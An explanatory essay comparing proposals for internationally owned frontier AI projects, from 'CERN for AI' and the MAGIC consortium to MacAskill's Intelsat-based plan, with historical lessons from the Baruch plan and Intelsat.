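# Joint international frontier AI projects: who would own, govern and use the most capable systems

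## What a joint frontier AI project is and what problem it is meant to solve

A joint frontier AI project is an organisation, owned and overseen by the governments of several countries, that develops the most capable artificial intelligence. None exists yet. Since 2017 researchers, think tanks and a few politicians have proposed one under various names, most often "a CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. The proposals differ so much that two supporters of the idea may want quite different things. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical means for policing AI hardware, describes international proposals in this area, some of which include a joint project, as no further along than concepts and early negotiation.

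A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Some of the proposals concern a later stage, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work.

### A few firms in two countries

Most of the compute (chips and data centres) needed to train and run frontier models is in two countries. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to the Paris Peace Forum's summary of *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). The rest of the world has roughly 5%. These figures date from November 2025, and a year of heavy construction may have changed them.

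Private companies build the most capable AI systems. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, where states took a much larger part. In the United States, one binding federal rule was aimed specifically at frontier development. This was Executive Order 14110, which required companies training large models to share safety test results with the government. The next administration overturned it, but the federal government has since moved partway back towards oversight. Under an order that President Trump signed in early June 2026, the National Security Agency is to define a threshold of dangerous cyber capability, which it will keep classified and share with the developers, according to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong. On that description, governments elsewhere, such as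 those in Brussels or Delhi, have no claim to know the threshold or help set it.

The company that owns a frontier model also decides how much of it outsiders can use, who may use it, for what, and at what price. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, wrote in Le Monde on 15 October 2026 that frontier models were "now indispensable to scientific progress", and he criticised companies that keep their advantages to themselves, as CNA reported in *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. Mensch had a commercial interest in making this argument, since Mistral was about to release a competing model for anyone to download, but most users do depend on terms set by a model's owner.

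Middle powers, countries with substantial economies and research but no frontier AI industry on the American or Chinese scale, worry about depending on foreign AI. The blueprint by Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues (2025) calls these countries "bridge powers" and treats a shared project as essential to their sovereignty. According to the Paris Peace Forum, they must either adopt foreign systems and risk coercion, or do without and be weaker in both their economies and their security.

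Others support the idea for safety reasons. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that governments expecting large geopolitical gains from AI have a reason to regulate their own developers lightly. They suggested, while calling the idea speculative, that a capable and neutral coalition could ease a race between countries by making it matter less if any one of them fell behind. The coalition could also offer membership, and with it access to its technology, to countries that accepted stricter regulation or limits on military AI.

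These two motives lead to the same institution but with different priorities. Someone worried about dependence wants a working model soon and wants to be able to use it, while someone worried about a race may be content with a slow project as long as nobody else moves faster.

### Why not publish the weights?

Mistral's own answer to concentration is to publish its models' weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without asking its developer. If every frontier developer published its weights, no company or government could cut off anyone's access to the models.

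People who think the models are dangerous cannot accept publishing the weights. In 2023, Ho and colleagues had already pointed to systems that could reinvent dangerous chemicals or help write cyberweapons, and anyone in the world could use such a capability against anyone else. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the service. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of these things, and it cannot recall the copies. Publication therefore reduces the owner's power by removing the one control that people worried about safety want someone to have.

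Keeping the weights secret does little more than delay others from reaching the same capability. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* also cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that without government help, it may be impossible for companies to stop a determined state from stealing weights. This gives people who want the weights kept secret a reason to want a state involved.

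Some supporters of open models also raise a more practical objection. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that a model, unlike ordinary software, needs compute, further training, deployment and oversight before it is useful, and that only a few organisations can supply these. A health ministry without a data centre could download a frontier model but could not run it. The paper proposes public infrastructure to run open models, which would help the ministry but would not satisfy those who object to publishing the models at all.

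Supporters propose shared ownership as a compromise between the two. The weights stay secret, as people concerned about safety want, but several governments control access to them rather than one company or one state. Whether this really checks power depends on what the governments share.

### Ownership, votes, physical control and access

"Sharing" an AI project can mean four things, and a country can have any of them without the others.

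Ownership is a stake in the organisation and its assets, such as buildings, chips and intellectual property, and perhaps a claim on its revenue. Founding members, the states that sign the first agreement, may have ownership rights that later members lack.

Votes give members a say in decisions such as whether to train a larger model or whom to admit. According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, each CERN member state has one vote in a council that decides by simple majority. The main alternative is weighted voting, in which some members' votes count for more, usually in proportion to how much they invest or use. Either system may require a supermajority, such as two thirds, which allows a blocking minority, a group with enough votes to stop a decision.

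Physical control is the ability to run the model, copy it, move it or switch it off, whether or not the statutes permit this. It belongs to the people with the weights, the passwords and the keys to the building. The two parties that matter most are the host state, where the data centres or staff are located, and the contractor, a company the project hires to do the technical development.

Access means permission to use the model on some set of terms. A user may be allowed only to send questions to a server that somebody else runs, or may also be allowed to study and adapt the model itself. Ho and colleagues note that companies often allow only the first kind, partly because they fear imitation. This can rule out socially valuable uses.

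Access to an AI model, physical control of it, ownership and votes do not always go together. An AI company's ordinary customers have only access. Someone who downloads an open model physically controls one copy but has no vote on how the company trains the next model. A government could own a tenth of a joint project and cast a tenth of the votes while all the data centres stand in another member's territory. If the host state ordered the staff to ignore the council, that government would keep its shares and votes but could not use or control the model.

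Physical control is the hardest of the four to divide. Each extra site with a copy of the weights gives another government some leverage, but it also gives thieves another place to break into. Sharing access carries a milder form of the same risk because, as Ho and colleagues warn, outsiders may imitate a widely deployed model or obtain its weights through the systems that serve it. A plan can share ownership and votes widely with little loss of security, so any plan that shares only those two deserves a close look.

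### What people mean by "a CERN for AI"

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, first used the phrase publicly at the AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). It has never had one agreed meaning. GCSP lists three possibilities: pooling resources to train frontier models, building socially useful applications, and doing fundamental research, including research on safety.

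Other sources distinguish more versions of the idea. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) starts from the premise that there has been no consistent view of such a body's form, function or purpose. It distinguishes five concepts and uses Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool, to assess what each might be worth. According to a comment beneath *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects under the label and found four meanings: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial labs, an international institute that tests models for safety, a means of keeping Europe competitive in compute, and a joint project to build frontier models. The commenter says that the AI model Claude helped write the comment, so the details deserve some caution. Only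 the last of the four would by definition build frontier models. A public counterweight might also do so, while a testing institute or a set of data centres need not.

Several well-known plans do intend to build:

- Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes many countries and companies pooling their resources in a single civilian development effort, possibly spread over several sites. He is not certain that it is the right plan overall, but thinks it deserves serious consideration.
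- The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) would bring frontier training runs together in one facility. An international agency would supervise the release of the resulting models, and only countries that committed to verifiable safe practices could import chips in large numbers.
- MAGIC, the Multilateral AGI Consortium, would share its breakthroughs only after proving them safe, while a global moratorium stopped everyone else from training above a set amount of computing power. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the plan.
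- The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* is a European version with a budget of €30–35 billion over three years for compute. Its core mission is to make AI trustworthy, and it would place several research bets at once.

These proposals share a label but differ in how far they would restrict other developers. MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and the Future of Life Institute's facility would come close to that. The European lab would be one more competitor. An exclusive project could slow the race if anyone could enforce the limit on outsiders, but it needs the consent of the countries that are ahead. A new competitor needs nobody's consent, but it would not slow the race. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* makes a similar distinction between merging the existing companies under a pause and founding a new lab to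 catch up with them. It rates the merger as useful but unrealistic, and the new lab as realistic but of little use for safety.

Some versions would not build frontier models. Marcus himself, who renewed his call in 2023 in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance*, has argued for a body that takes safety research beyond what any one company or country could do. Chatham House says such a body would have its own data centres and privileged access to the companies' models and training data, and would produce public goods that profit-seeking firms undersupply, such as robustness tests and auditing tools. The weakness is that it would probably not control the most capable systems. It would depend on the companies for information about those systems and have access on the companies' conditions, without ownership, votes or physical control.

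The loosest use of the phrase also has the most official backing. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the EU wanted to replicate CERN's success, and announced large public data centres that she called "gigafactories". When Swissinfo asked whether Switzerland, which hosts CERN, could join, a Commission spokeswoman replied that the initiative was normally for EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic (*Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*). A Science|Business viewpoint is titled *The European Commission is playing with words*, which is fair on this point, because data centres for European companies and researchers may be worth having but are not a joint frontier project.

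### The 2023 blueprint

Ho and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, sorted the international functions of AI governance into four model institutions. Two of these would make rules or inform the people who do. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, and an Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. The other two would work on the technology itself.

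The Frontier AI Collaborative would be an international public-private partnership that gives countries access to advanced AI they would otherwise lack. It might develop frontier models itself, or buy access from existing developers and pass it on. The paper's table of functions lists distributing AI as a "yes" for spreading beneficial technology, and developing it as a "maybe". The precedents are Gavi, which finances vaccines for poor countries, the nuclear fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the Atomic Development Authority, which was proposed by diplomats after the Second World War but never created.

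The AI Safety Project would give leading researchers compute and access to advanced models so that they could work on reducing the risks. Ho and colleagues compare this project, not the Collaborative, to CERN and the fusion project ITER. In their early and influential paper, building frontier models was only an optional function of the Collaborative. Later proposals used the CERN name for projects whose main purpose was to build frontier models.

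The paper's doubts about each institution also apply to a joint project. The Safety Project could fail to get adequate access to the companies' models, and might draw safety researchers away from the labs where they are most needed. The Collaborative exists to spread powerful AI, so if the most powerful systems are general-purpose and easy to copy, it may spread dangerous uses along with good ones. Poor countries might also gain little from access alone if they lack the infrastructure and training to use the systems.

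This debate has produced four positions. Some people want one worldwide project, as in the MAGIC plan. Others want a coalition led by the United States. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an allied public-private partnership alongside domestic regulation, an inspection agency and an agreement on chips. Popa-Fabre and colleagues want the bridge powers to build without the United States or China. Critics of all three would work on binding international limits instead. They disagree on four questions: whether voting rules can restrain the largest member, whether votes bind whoever holds the machines, who may use the models and on what terms, and whether governments could form such a project in time and keep it at the frontier.

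## The case for one worldwide project

An AI developer that pauses to make its system safer falls behind those that don't. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes how the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other labs worked to comparable standards. OpenAI proposes common standards for a field of many competing companies. Supporters of a single worldwide project think competitors will always have a reason to skimp on safety, and would prefer no competition at the frontier.

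Their main argument is that a single project could take the time to make AI safe. Nobody yet knows how to keep AI reliably under human control as it grows more capable than people. Brundage points out that the people who might work it out are scattered across rival organisations, so the best safety engineer helps only one of them. A project with a long lead could put all these people on the same problem and slow down when they got stuck. A small rival would gain little by neglecting safety, because it could not catch up. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, expects such a lead to matter most during an "intelligence explosion", when AI does the work of improving AI and progress becomes extremely fast. In *An international project to develop AGI*, he argues that a developer would then gain a great deal from being able to pause now and then, even briefly.

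MacAskill also expects a monopoly to make the weights easier to secure, since thieves would have only one developer to steal from. If several governments owned that developer, no single country would control superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), which he thinks would lower the risk of a world dictatorship. Critics reply that one project concentrates power. Brundage argues that because advanced AI puts everyone at risk, it is only fair that everyone shares in the benefits and that the project is accountable to more people than one company's shareholders or one country's citizens.

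All of these arguments except the one about fairness hold only if the project is far ahead of everyone else or a ban keeps everyone else out of frontier AI development.

### The Multinational AGI Consortium

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the most complete plan for a ban in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Only the consortium could train AI systems above a compute limit. To enforce this, governments that signed the treaty would order cloud providers, which rent out data centres, to block larger training runs on their territory, and would check one another's compliance. They would also track advanced chips and refuse to export them, or the equipment for making them, to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

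Hausenloy and colleagues suggested limiting each training run to 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, put that at around the size of ChatGPT, and every leading developer has since gone far past it. A limit at that level today would stop companies from training ordinary commercial models as well as frontier ones. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that the limit would also have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power. In 2023 they cited an estimate that perhaps 30 organisations worldwide could assemble enough chips for a state-of-the-art model. Each cut in the limit would bring more organisations under the ban and make it harder to police.

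Inside the consortium, researchers would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and try to rebuild them in a form that people can understand, with known limits on their abilities. They would move to more capable models only after proving the current ones safe. If they couldn't prove this, they would stop and wait. The authors admit that they have little evidence that these designs will work. They also admit that the designs would perform worse, which is one reason they want the consortium to have a monopoly, since the less safe system would win in a competitive market.

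Security would be close to that of a nuclear weapons programme. The facility would have no connection to the internet, and staff would know only their own part of the work and could be imprisoned for breaching confidentiality. Former employees could not take similar jobs elsewhere. One proposed location is a neutral site such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

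Any country could join. Hausenloy and colleagues see a conflict between open membership and tight security, so they propose that many countries take part in the ban but few people take part in the most advanced research. In return, members would receive the results, starting with scientific findings from specialised systems, such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to share once discovered. Later, if general-purpose systems proved safe, members would share the profits from their use. The proposal includes no formula for dividing the profits and no voting rule for deciding when a system is safe.

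In *Taking control*, Miotti also gives the consortium emergency powers. It would maintain a "kill switch" for halting training runs and withdrawing models already in use, and run regular drills to time shutdowns. It would also regulate companies working just below the limit and prevent illegal development above it. The same organisation would hold the monopoly, police it and judge whether its own research was safe. Nuclear regulators are usually separate from the operators they inspect, and the consortium would need a similar separation.

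The 2023 plan does not explain how to get governments to agree. Under it, the United States and a few other countries would impose national bans first and turn them into a treaty later. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) provides useful draft text, but the lack of a text was never the main obstacle. By September 2026 Miotti was focusing on prohibition itself. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he called on governments to outlaw superintelligence worldwide, starting with agreements between pairs of countries.

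### Brundage's four steps

Former OpenAI employee Miles Brundage would start with cooperation and leaves open whether competing with the project would ever become illegal. A small group of companies and countries would work through four overlapping steps, and others would join over time.

1. They would develop secure chips and data centres. Brundage observes that today's large AI data centres are insecure and the secure ones are small. The step succeeds when nobody can remove a model's weights without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people.
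2. They would pool safety research. Companies would attack one another's models to find faults, outside scientists would study the most capable systems under secure conditions, and the members would agree on rules for building larger ones. The public would have a say in how much risk to accept, for example whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe is tolerable.
3. They would combine chips, engineers and trade secrets to push one system, or a few, well beyond human ability.
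4. They would distribute the benefits, mostly through remote access and weaker versions of the models.

Brundage calls the third step the most dangerous. He expects progress to speed up then, because the project would have more computing power than any company has now and would know every company's secrets. He thinks even a fairly reckless version might be safer than leaving companies to reach the same capabilities separately. That depends on the first two steps having worked, and the companies would keep improving their models during both. The respite from competition that justifies the project would therefore come only after years of further competition.

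His way of starting is more practical than a worldwide ban. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second would match it, the first would then raise its share to 3%, and so on, so that nobody takes a large risk at any one step. Members could also sign commitments that take effect only once enough others have signed.

### Hassabis at Davos

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if all the other big AI companies agreed to one. He said he thought so, and that he had long hoped the last steps to AGI would take place in an international equivalent of CERN, where the best scientists would work with philosophers, social scientists and economists. He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would not help unless the world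 agreed on some minimum standards. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright.

Hassabis expressed a hope, but did not propose members, a budget or rules. In another Davos session, transcribed by the World Economic Forum, he said that the technical risks could be solved with time and collaboration, but that this would be much harder if separate projects raced one another. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, called a CERN-like organisation "a million years from where we are".

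His later proposal was more modest. According to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*, in July 2026 he asked the United States to set up a standards body, funded largely by industry. Developers would submit models to it up to 30 days before release. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* reported that the body could also coordinate a slowdown if necessary. By August he was comparing its eventual international role to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026). The body would test models while companies continued to build them separately.

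### China, companies and secrecy

Hausenloy and colleagues want China to be a founder if possible, sponsoring the project jointly with the United States. Brundage wants the United States to lead from the beginning, with its closest intelligence allies and the countries that supply the chip industry, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. He thinks China could join once the security work has succeeded, and that the members cannot put off deciding on its membership for long. Hassabis's remarks imply that China must at least accept common standards, since he sees no use in a purely Western pause.

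The difference is larger for companies. The consortium would shut them out of frontier development and leave them with specialised systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection. Brundage's plan requires companies as members, and he gives government money, prestige and protection from harsher regulation or nationalisation as reasons for them to join. He also expects them to need an exemption from competition law, which normally forbids rivals from cooperating this closely.

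Hausenloy and colleagues would screen research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. They worry that a method for getting more out of small models could make the largest ones far more powerful. Brundage would keep the weights secret but make most other things public and strongly protect whistleblowers, because outsiders might see a secretive project as an attempt to win the race. He would experiment with dividing technical secrets among staff but would stop if it destroyed trust. Hassabis wants society as a whole to help decide what the technology is for, which is hard to imagine if the consortium works in secret.

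### Restricting only the dangerous capabilities

In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill objects that a ban on all large training runs would also stop useful work, and he proposes a narrower monopoly. Only the international project would be allowed to train models that are both above a high compute threshold and intended to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce something catastrophic such as an engineered pathogen. Other developers could still train any other model.

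He singles out AI research because he thinks most of the other dangers follow from automating it. Once AI can improve AI without people, a system that is easy to control could quickly be replaced by one that isn't, and a developer could turn a small lead into a decisive one.

The law could require companies to get a permit for each large training run, or it could ban the dangerous capability and punish offenders. MacAskill thinks permits would be more restrictive but a ban would be riskier. He compares the ban to the law on financial fraud, which courts enforce even though nobody can list every form of fraud in advance. Few companies can afford large training runs, so inspectors could test models periodically during training or work inside the companies. Governments would pay for helpful capabilities, such as forecasting and policy analysis, through grants, prizes and promises to buy. Countries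 outside the project would still get much of the technology, so they would have less reason to race.

MacAskill says in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) that he is uncertain whether this is technically feasible. The rules might miss a dangerous capability, or someone might add a forbidden capability to a permitted model with a little more training. A reader commenting on the proposal also asks how to define an AI that can do AI research. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said at Davos that some of his engineers no longer write code themselves and let the model do it. He expected models that are good at both coding and research to speed up the building of the next model. Programming is both an ordinary commercial use of AI and a large part of AI research, so a rule that allowed the commercial use but forbade the research would have to separate two uses of the same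 skill. This seems to me the weakest point of an otherwise attractive plan.

### What CERN's record supports

CERN took almost five years to become a legal organisation. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a shared European laboratory in December 1949, twelve states signed the Convention in July 1953, and it came into force in September 1954. The laboratory's first world-leading accelerator started up in November 1959, ten years after the proposal. At Davos, Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of this decade, and Amodei expected it sooner. An AI project founded at CERN's pace might not be ready until after the AI it was supposed to manage had been built.

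CERN's work also differs from that of a frontier AI project. Article II of the Convention limits CERN to fundamental and closely related research, states that it shall have "no concern with work for military requirements", and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. A frontier AI project would produce models with obvious commercial and military uses and would have to keep the weights secret. Brundage adopts CERN's civilian purpose but is unsure about ruling out military work, and considers letting the project do defensive work. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN as a precedent for physically concentrating equipment, but they cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, as the precedent for secrecy.

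CERN never had a monopoly. Its members kept their national laboratories, and two non-members, the United States and the Soviet Union, built competing accelerators, so no country had to give up its own research for CERN to exist. CERN does show that governments can share an expensive machine soon after a war. West Germany and communist Yugoslavia were both founding members. Each member state had one vote, and the science had no immediate military use.

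### The atomic monopoly that failed

In 1946 the United States proposed something much closer to a worldwide AI project. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee on the control of atomic energy. Its consultants, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, did not believe inspection alone would work. As long as countries could legally run plants that made bomb material, inspectors would have to work out what each government meant to do with it. The Acheson-Lilienthal report recommended an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and operate all the dangerous plants itself. Any such plant run by a national government would then be a violation, whatever its purpose, and would give other countries a warning. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no government could seize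 them all.

The consortium's ban on large training runs follows the same logic. MacAskill's variant resembles another part of the report, which left safe activities such as medical research to individual countries. The consultants hoped that "denatured" nuclear fuel, altered to make it unsuitable for bombs, would make more activities safe enough to leave to them. Denaturing was a weaker barrier than they hoped, because a determined government could enrich the uranium again and could make a bomb even from poor-quality plutonium. Restrictions on AI would fail in a similar way if somebody retrained a permitted model for a forbidden purpose.

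Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen for the task, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones first. At the end of December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American position by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

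The order of the steps was a large part of the problem. The Soviet government would have had to admit inspectors and abandon its own programme before the United States gave up its weapons, and the Americans would still have known how to build them. It would also have lost its veto in an organisation where the United States had most of the votes. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, so perhaps no terms would have satisfied him. China would face a similar choice if a worldwide AI project asked it to close its own frontier programmes and rely on one that American engineers had largely built.

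Brundage accepts that his plan might fail as Baruch's did, but sees two differences. First, private companies developed frontier AI, so it did not begin as a weapon in government hands. Second, chip production has bottlenecks that bomb production did not, above all the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of a machine essential for the most advanced chips. I would not rely too heavily on the second difference. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it lacked good uranium, but it took only four. Brundage himself says China is rapidly building its own chip supply chain.

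### Deadlock and authoritarian members

Even if every major power joined, they might not be able to run the project together. Brundage worries that the members might agree only on what the most reluctant one will accept, and that a country with a secret AI programme might use its votes to slow the shared one. He suggests giving some decisions to randomly chosen people with no stake in the outcome. MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies, and would give even them a say in only a few decisions, to keep the project from getting stuck in bureaucracy. A worldwide body would give the Chinese government and other authoritarian governments some influence over a technology that might determine who holds power.

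The effect of deadlock depends on the project's design. In the consortium, nobody may build a more capable system until researchers have proved it safe, so a divided council would leave the ban in place, which the ban's supporters could accept. But a large member might lose patience and leave with its chips and scientists. In Brundage's plan, outsiders may still be building, so a deadlocked project would fall behind. Keeping authoritarian members out of the research while binding them to the ban would protect the secrets, but it would offer them the bargain that the Soviet Union refused.

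Supporters of a worldwide project reply that leaving China out also has a drawback. Amodei said at Davos that Anthropic could not simply slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. A Western project without China would also find it hard to slow down. So far, the countries asking for a worldwide arrangement are mostly not the ones that would have to stop. In September 2026, 20 countries and the European Union called on UN members to explore a new international institution for AI, but the United States, China and India did not sign, according to The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*. Amodei proposes ending sales of advanced chips to China, which he thinks would leave only competition between Western companies, and they could settle that among themselves.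 If he is right about the chips, a coalition of allies could gain the time it needs without giving China a vote.

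## The case for a coalition led by the United States

A US-led coalition of allies would not need China's agreement, and it would not leave AGI to the United States alone. MacAskill sets out the fullest version of this case in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He wants the project to have a monopoly on developing AGI, along with some check against the leading country becoming a dictatorship. Several democracies could provide that check because each would fear the others and demand limits on their power. One democracy might elect a leader who wants to rule alone, but the median leader of a group of democracies is much less likely to want that.

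Leaving most decisions to the United States would also give it a reason to take part. MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites.

### Why the United States shared its satellites

In the summer of 1960 AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, told the federal regulator that it planned a worldwide satellite system. Rose Hadshar and MacAskill explain in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) why officials disliked the idea. AT&T favoured satellites in medium orbits, which needed expensive ground stations. Most of its traffic was between America and Europe, so it had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries. The State Department did not want a company negotiating with foreign governments on such a politically important matter. The military wanted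 geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth and work with simple, portable ground stations.

Competition with the Soviet Union made the matter urgent. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. In May he promised Congress a moon landing and a global satellite system. The Soviet Union was ahead in space overall, but the United States led in communications satellites. American officials hoped a system that reached developing countries would help keep them from becoming communist.

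Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in August 1962, creating COMSAT, a private company mandated to build a satellite communications system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph carriers received half the shares and the public received the other half. Several senators had filibustered the bill that summer because they wanted America to keep the technology and lease circuits to everyone else. Abbott Washburn, who later led the American delegation to the Intelsat talks, described the fight in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985).

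Allies had almost no part in the decision to share Intelsat. According to Hadshar and MacAskill, they put no substantial pressure on the United States, which committed to a shared system before it had a serious plan for one. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that the United States will share a valuable technology when sharing serves its own purposes, but it does little to show that allies can make it share.

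### The bargain of 1964

Within a month of the Act, American officials had decided to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the talks. They feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays and that countries at a large conference would demand one vote each. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised that they lacked the technology, and negotiated as a bloc instead. The Americans insisted on bringing in Japan, Canada and Australia as a counterweight. The parties signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after the Act.

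The United States got a majority of the votes, and COMSAT ran the system. The allies got part ownership, free access to the technical information and a chance to compete for contracts. They also got a promise that all members would later negotiate permanent rules, which everyone expected to favour the United States less.

The State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), written before the first joint meeting, in Rome, said that American bargaining power might be "at its peak" in the early years, while the United States had a monopoly on rockets and satellite technology. It predicted that Europe would ask for assurances about the final organisation in return for letting COMSAT manage the interim one. The United States wanted control while the main technical choices, such as which orbit to use, were still open, and it was giving up later influence that it expected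 to lose anyway. Europe could wait because it expected to be stronger later.

COMSAT launched Intelsat's first satellite in April 1965, and by 1969 Intelsat covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Soviet Union stayed out, despite several American invitations to discuss a common system. In one meeting, Soviet officials questioned an American majority based on telephone traffic, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*. The Soviet Union's own system, Intersputnik, remained tiny.

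### How the United States kept its promise

The talks on permanent rules opened in February 1969 and took 27 months, Washburn recalled, though the first head of the American delegation had thought one conference would be enough. By then Intelsat had 69 members, and most wanted an international organisation in place of an American-dominated one. According to the American briefing paper *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, the United States had proposed keeping COMSAT as manager "at least for the present". It also wanted Intelsat to remain the only system, while the Europeans wanted the right to build a regional one.

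Japan and Australia broke the deadlock in 1970 with a package of compromises. Under the definitive agreements, in force from February 1973, the United States lost its majority, COMSAT handed over management of Intelsat after a transition, and members could set up regional systems. Members had to submit these systems to Intelsat for review but could ignore a negative finding without penalty.

These were real concessions, though the United States gave up less than it might seem. Washburn said COMSAT's managers already expected their share to shrink, because other countries' use of the system was growing faster than America's. The United States also still had the rockets, and Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. During the negotiations, an American official told a European minister that the United States could not promise in advance to launch satellites that Intelsat had ruled against,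 according to a State Department record.

The lack of penalties later helped the United States. In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat, and Washburn observed the following year that the other members, by then about 110, had no way to punish it. Fibre-optic cables took over much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s. With the Cold War over, the United States also had less interest in winning over developing countries by satellite. The member governments privatised Intelsat in 2001.

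### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill published his plan, Intelsat for AGI, on 26 January 2026. He calls it work in progress, from a line of research he doesn't currently plan to pursue, and says he is sure many details are wrong. He tentatively considers such a project the best feasible option, but worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. He has grown more hesitant since first writing the plan, and now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly mild and that companies would solve how to control AI for ordinary commercial reasons. Part of his aim is to have a detailed plan ready in case political opinion changes suddenly.

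The plan has nine founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making advanced chips, which gives them bargaining power. MacAskill concedes that this group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but doubts that the United States would accept a broader one.

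MacAskill leaves Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips, off the list to make China more likely to join later. Any country, including China, could become an ordinary member. Taiwan could too, under the name "Chinese Taipei", which it uses at the World Trade Organization. Companies worth more than $1 trillion could buy shares.

The plan's summary describes a complete ban on members training frontier models outside the project, but the draft treaty would allow some outside training. A member could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approved and could check that the model would not be able to automate much of AI research. This threshold is a thousand times the limit in the 2023 consortium plan, and the project could change it as algorithms improved. The arrangement is MacAskill's narrow monopoly on automating AI research, and it has the same problem of definition.

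The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Governments could help by ordering chips years in advance, commissioning power plants and waiving planning rules. The aim is to gain a lead large enough that the project could pause development.

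This would bring AGI forward. MacAskill accepts that because he expects AI systems to do much of the safety research, so he would rather have extra time after those systems exist than before. The trade-off makes sense only if the project's members keep cooperating. If they fell out after paying for the largest training run in history, they would have shortened everyone's time to prepare without gaining the ability to pause.

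All these terms would be interim. The members would agree on permanent ones within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

### What the United States would gain

MacAskill's first reason for the United States to join is that allies would share the cost of the largest training run, which he expects to reach $1 trillion by the end of the decade. But the United States would own 52% of the project, and the plan sets aside another 10% for countries that stay outside and follow its rules. If those countries pay nothing, the United States would pay about 58% of the cost. If the run were three times as large as it would otherwise have been, and cost rose in proportion to size, the United States would pay about 1.7 times the full cost of the smaller run. If it were ten times as large, the United States would pay almost six times that cost.

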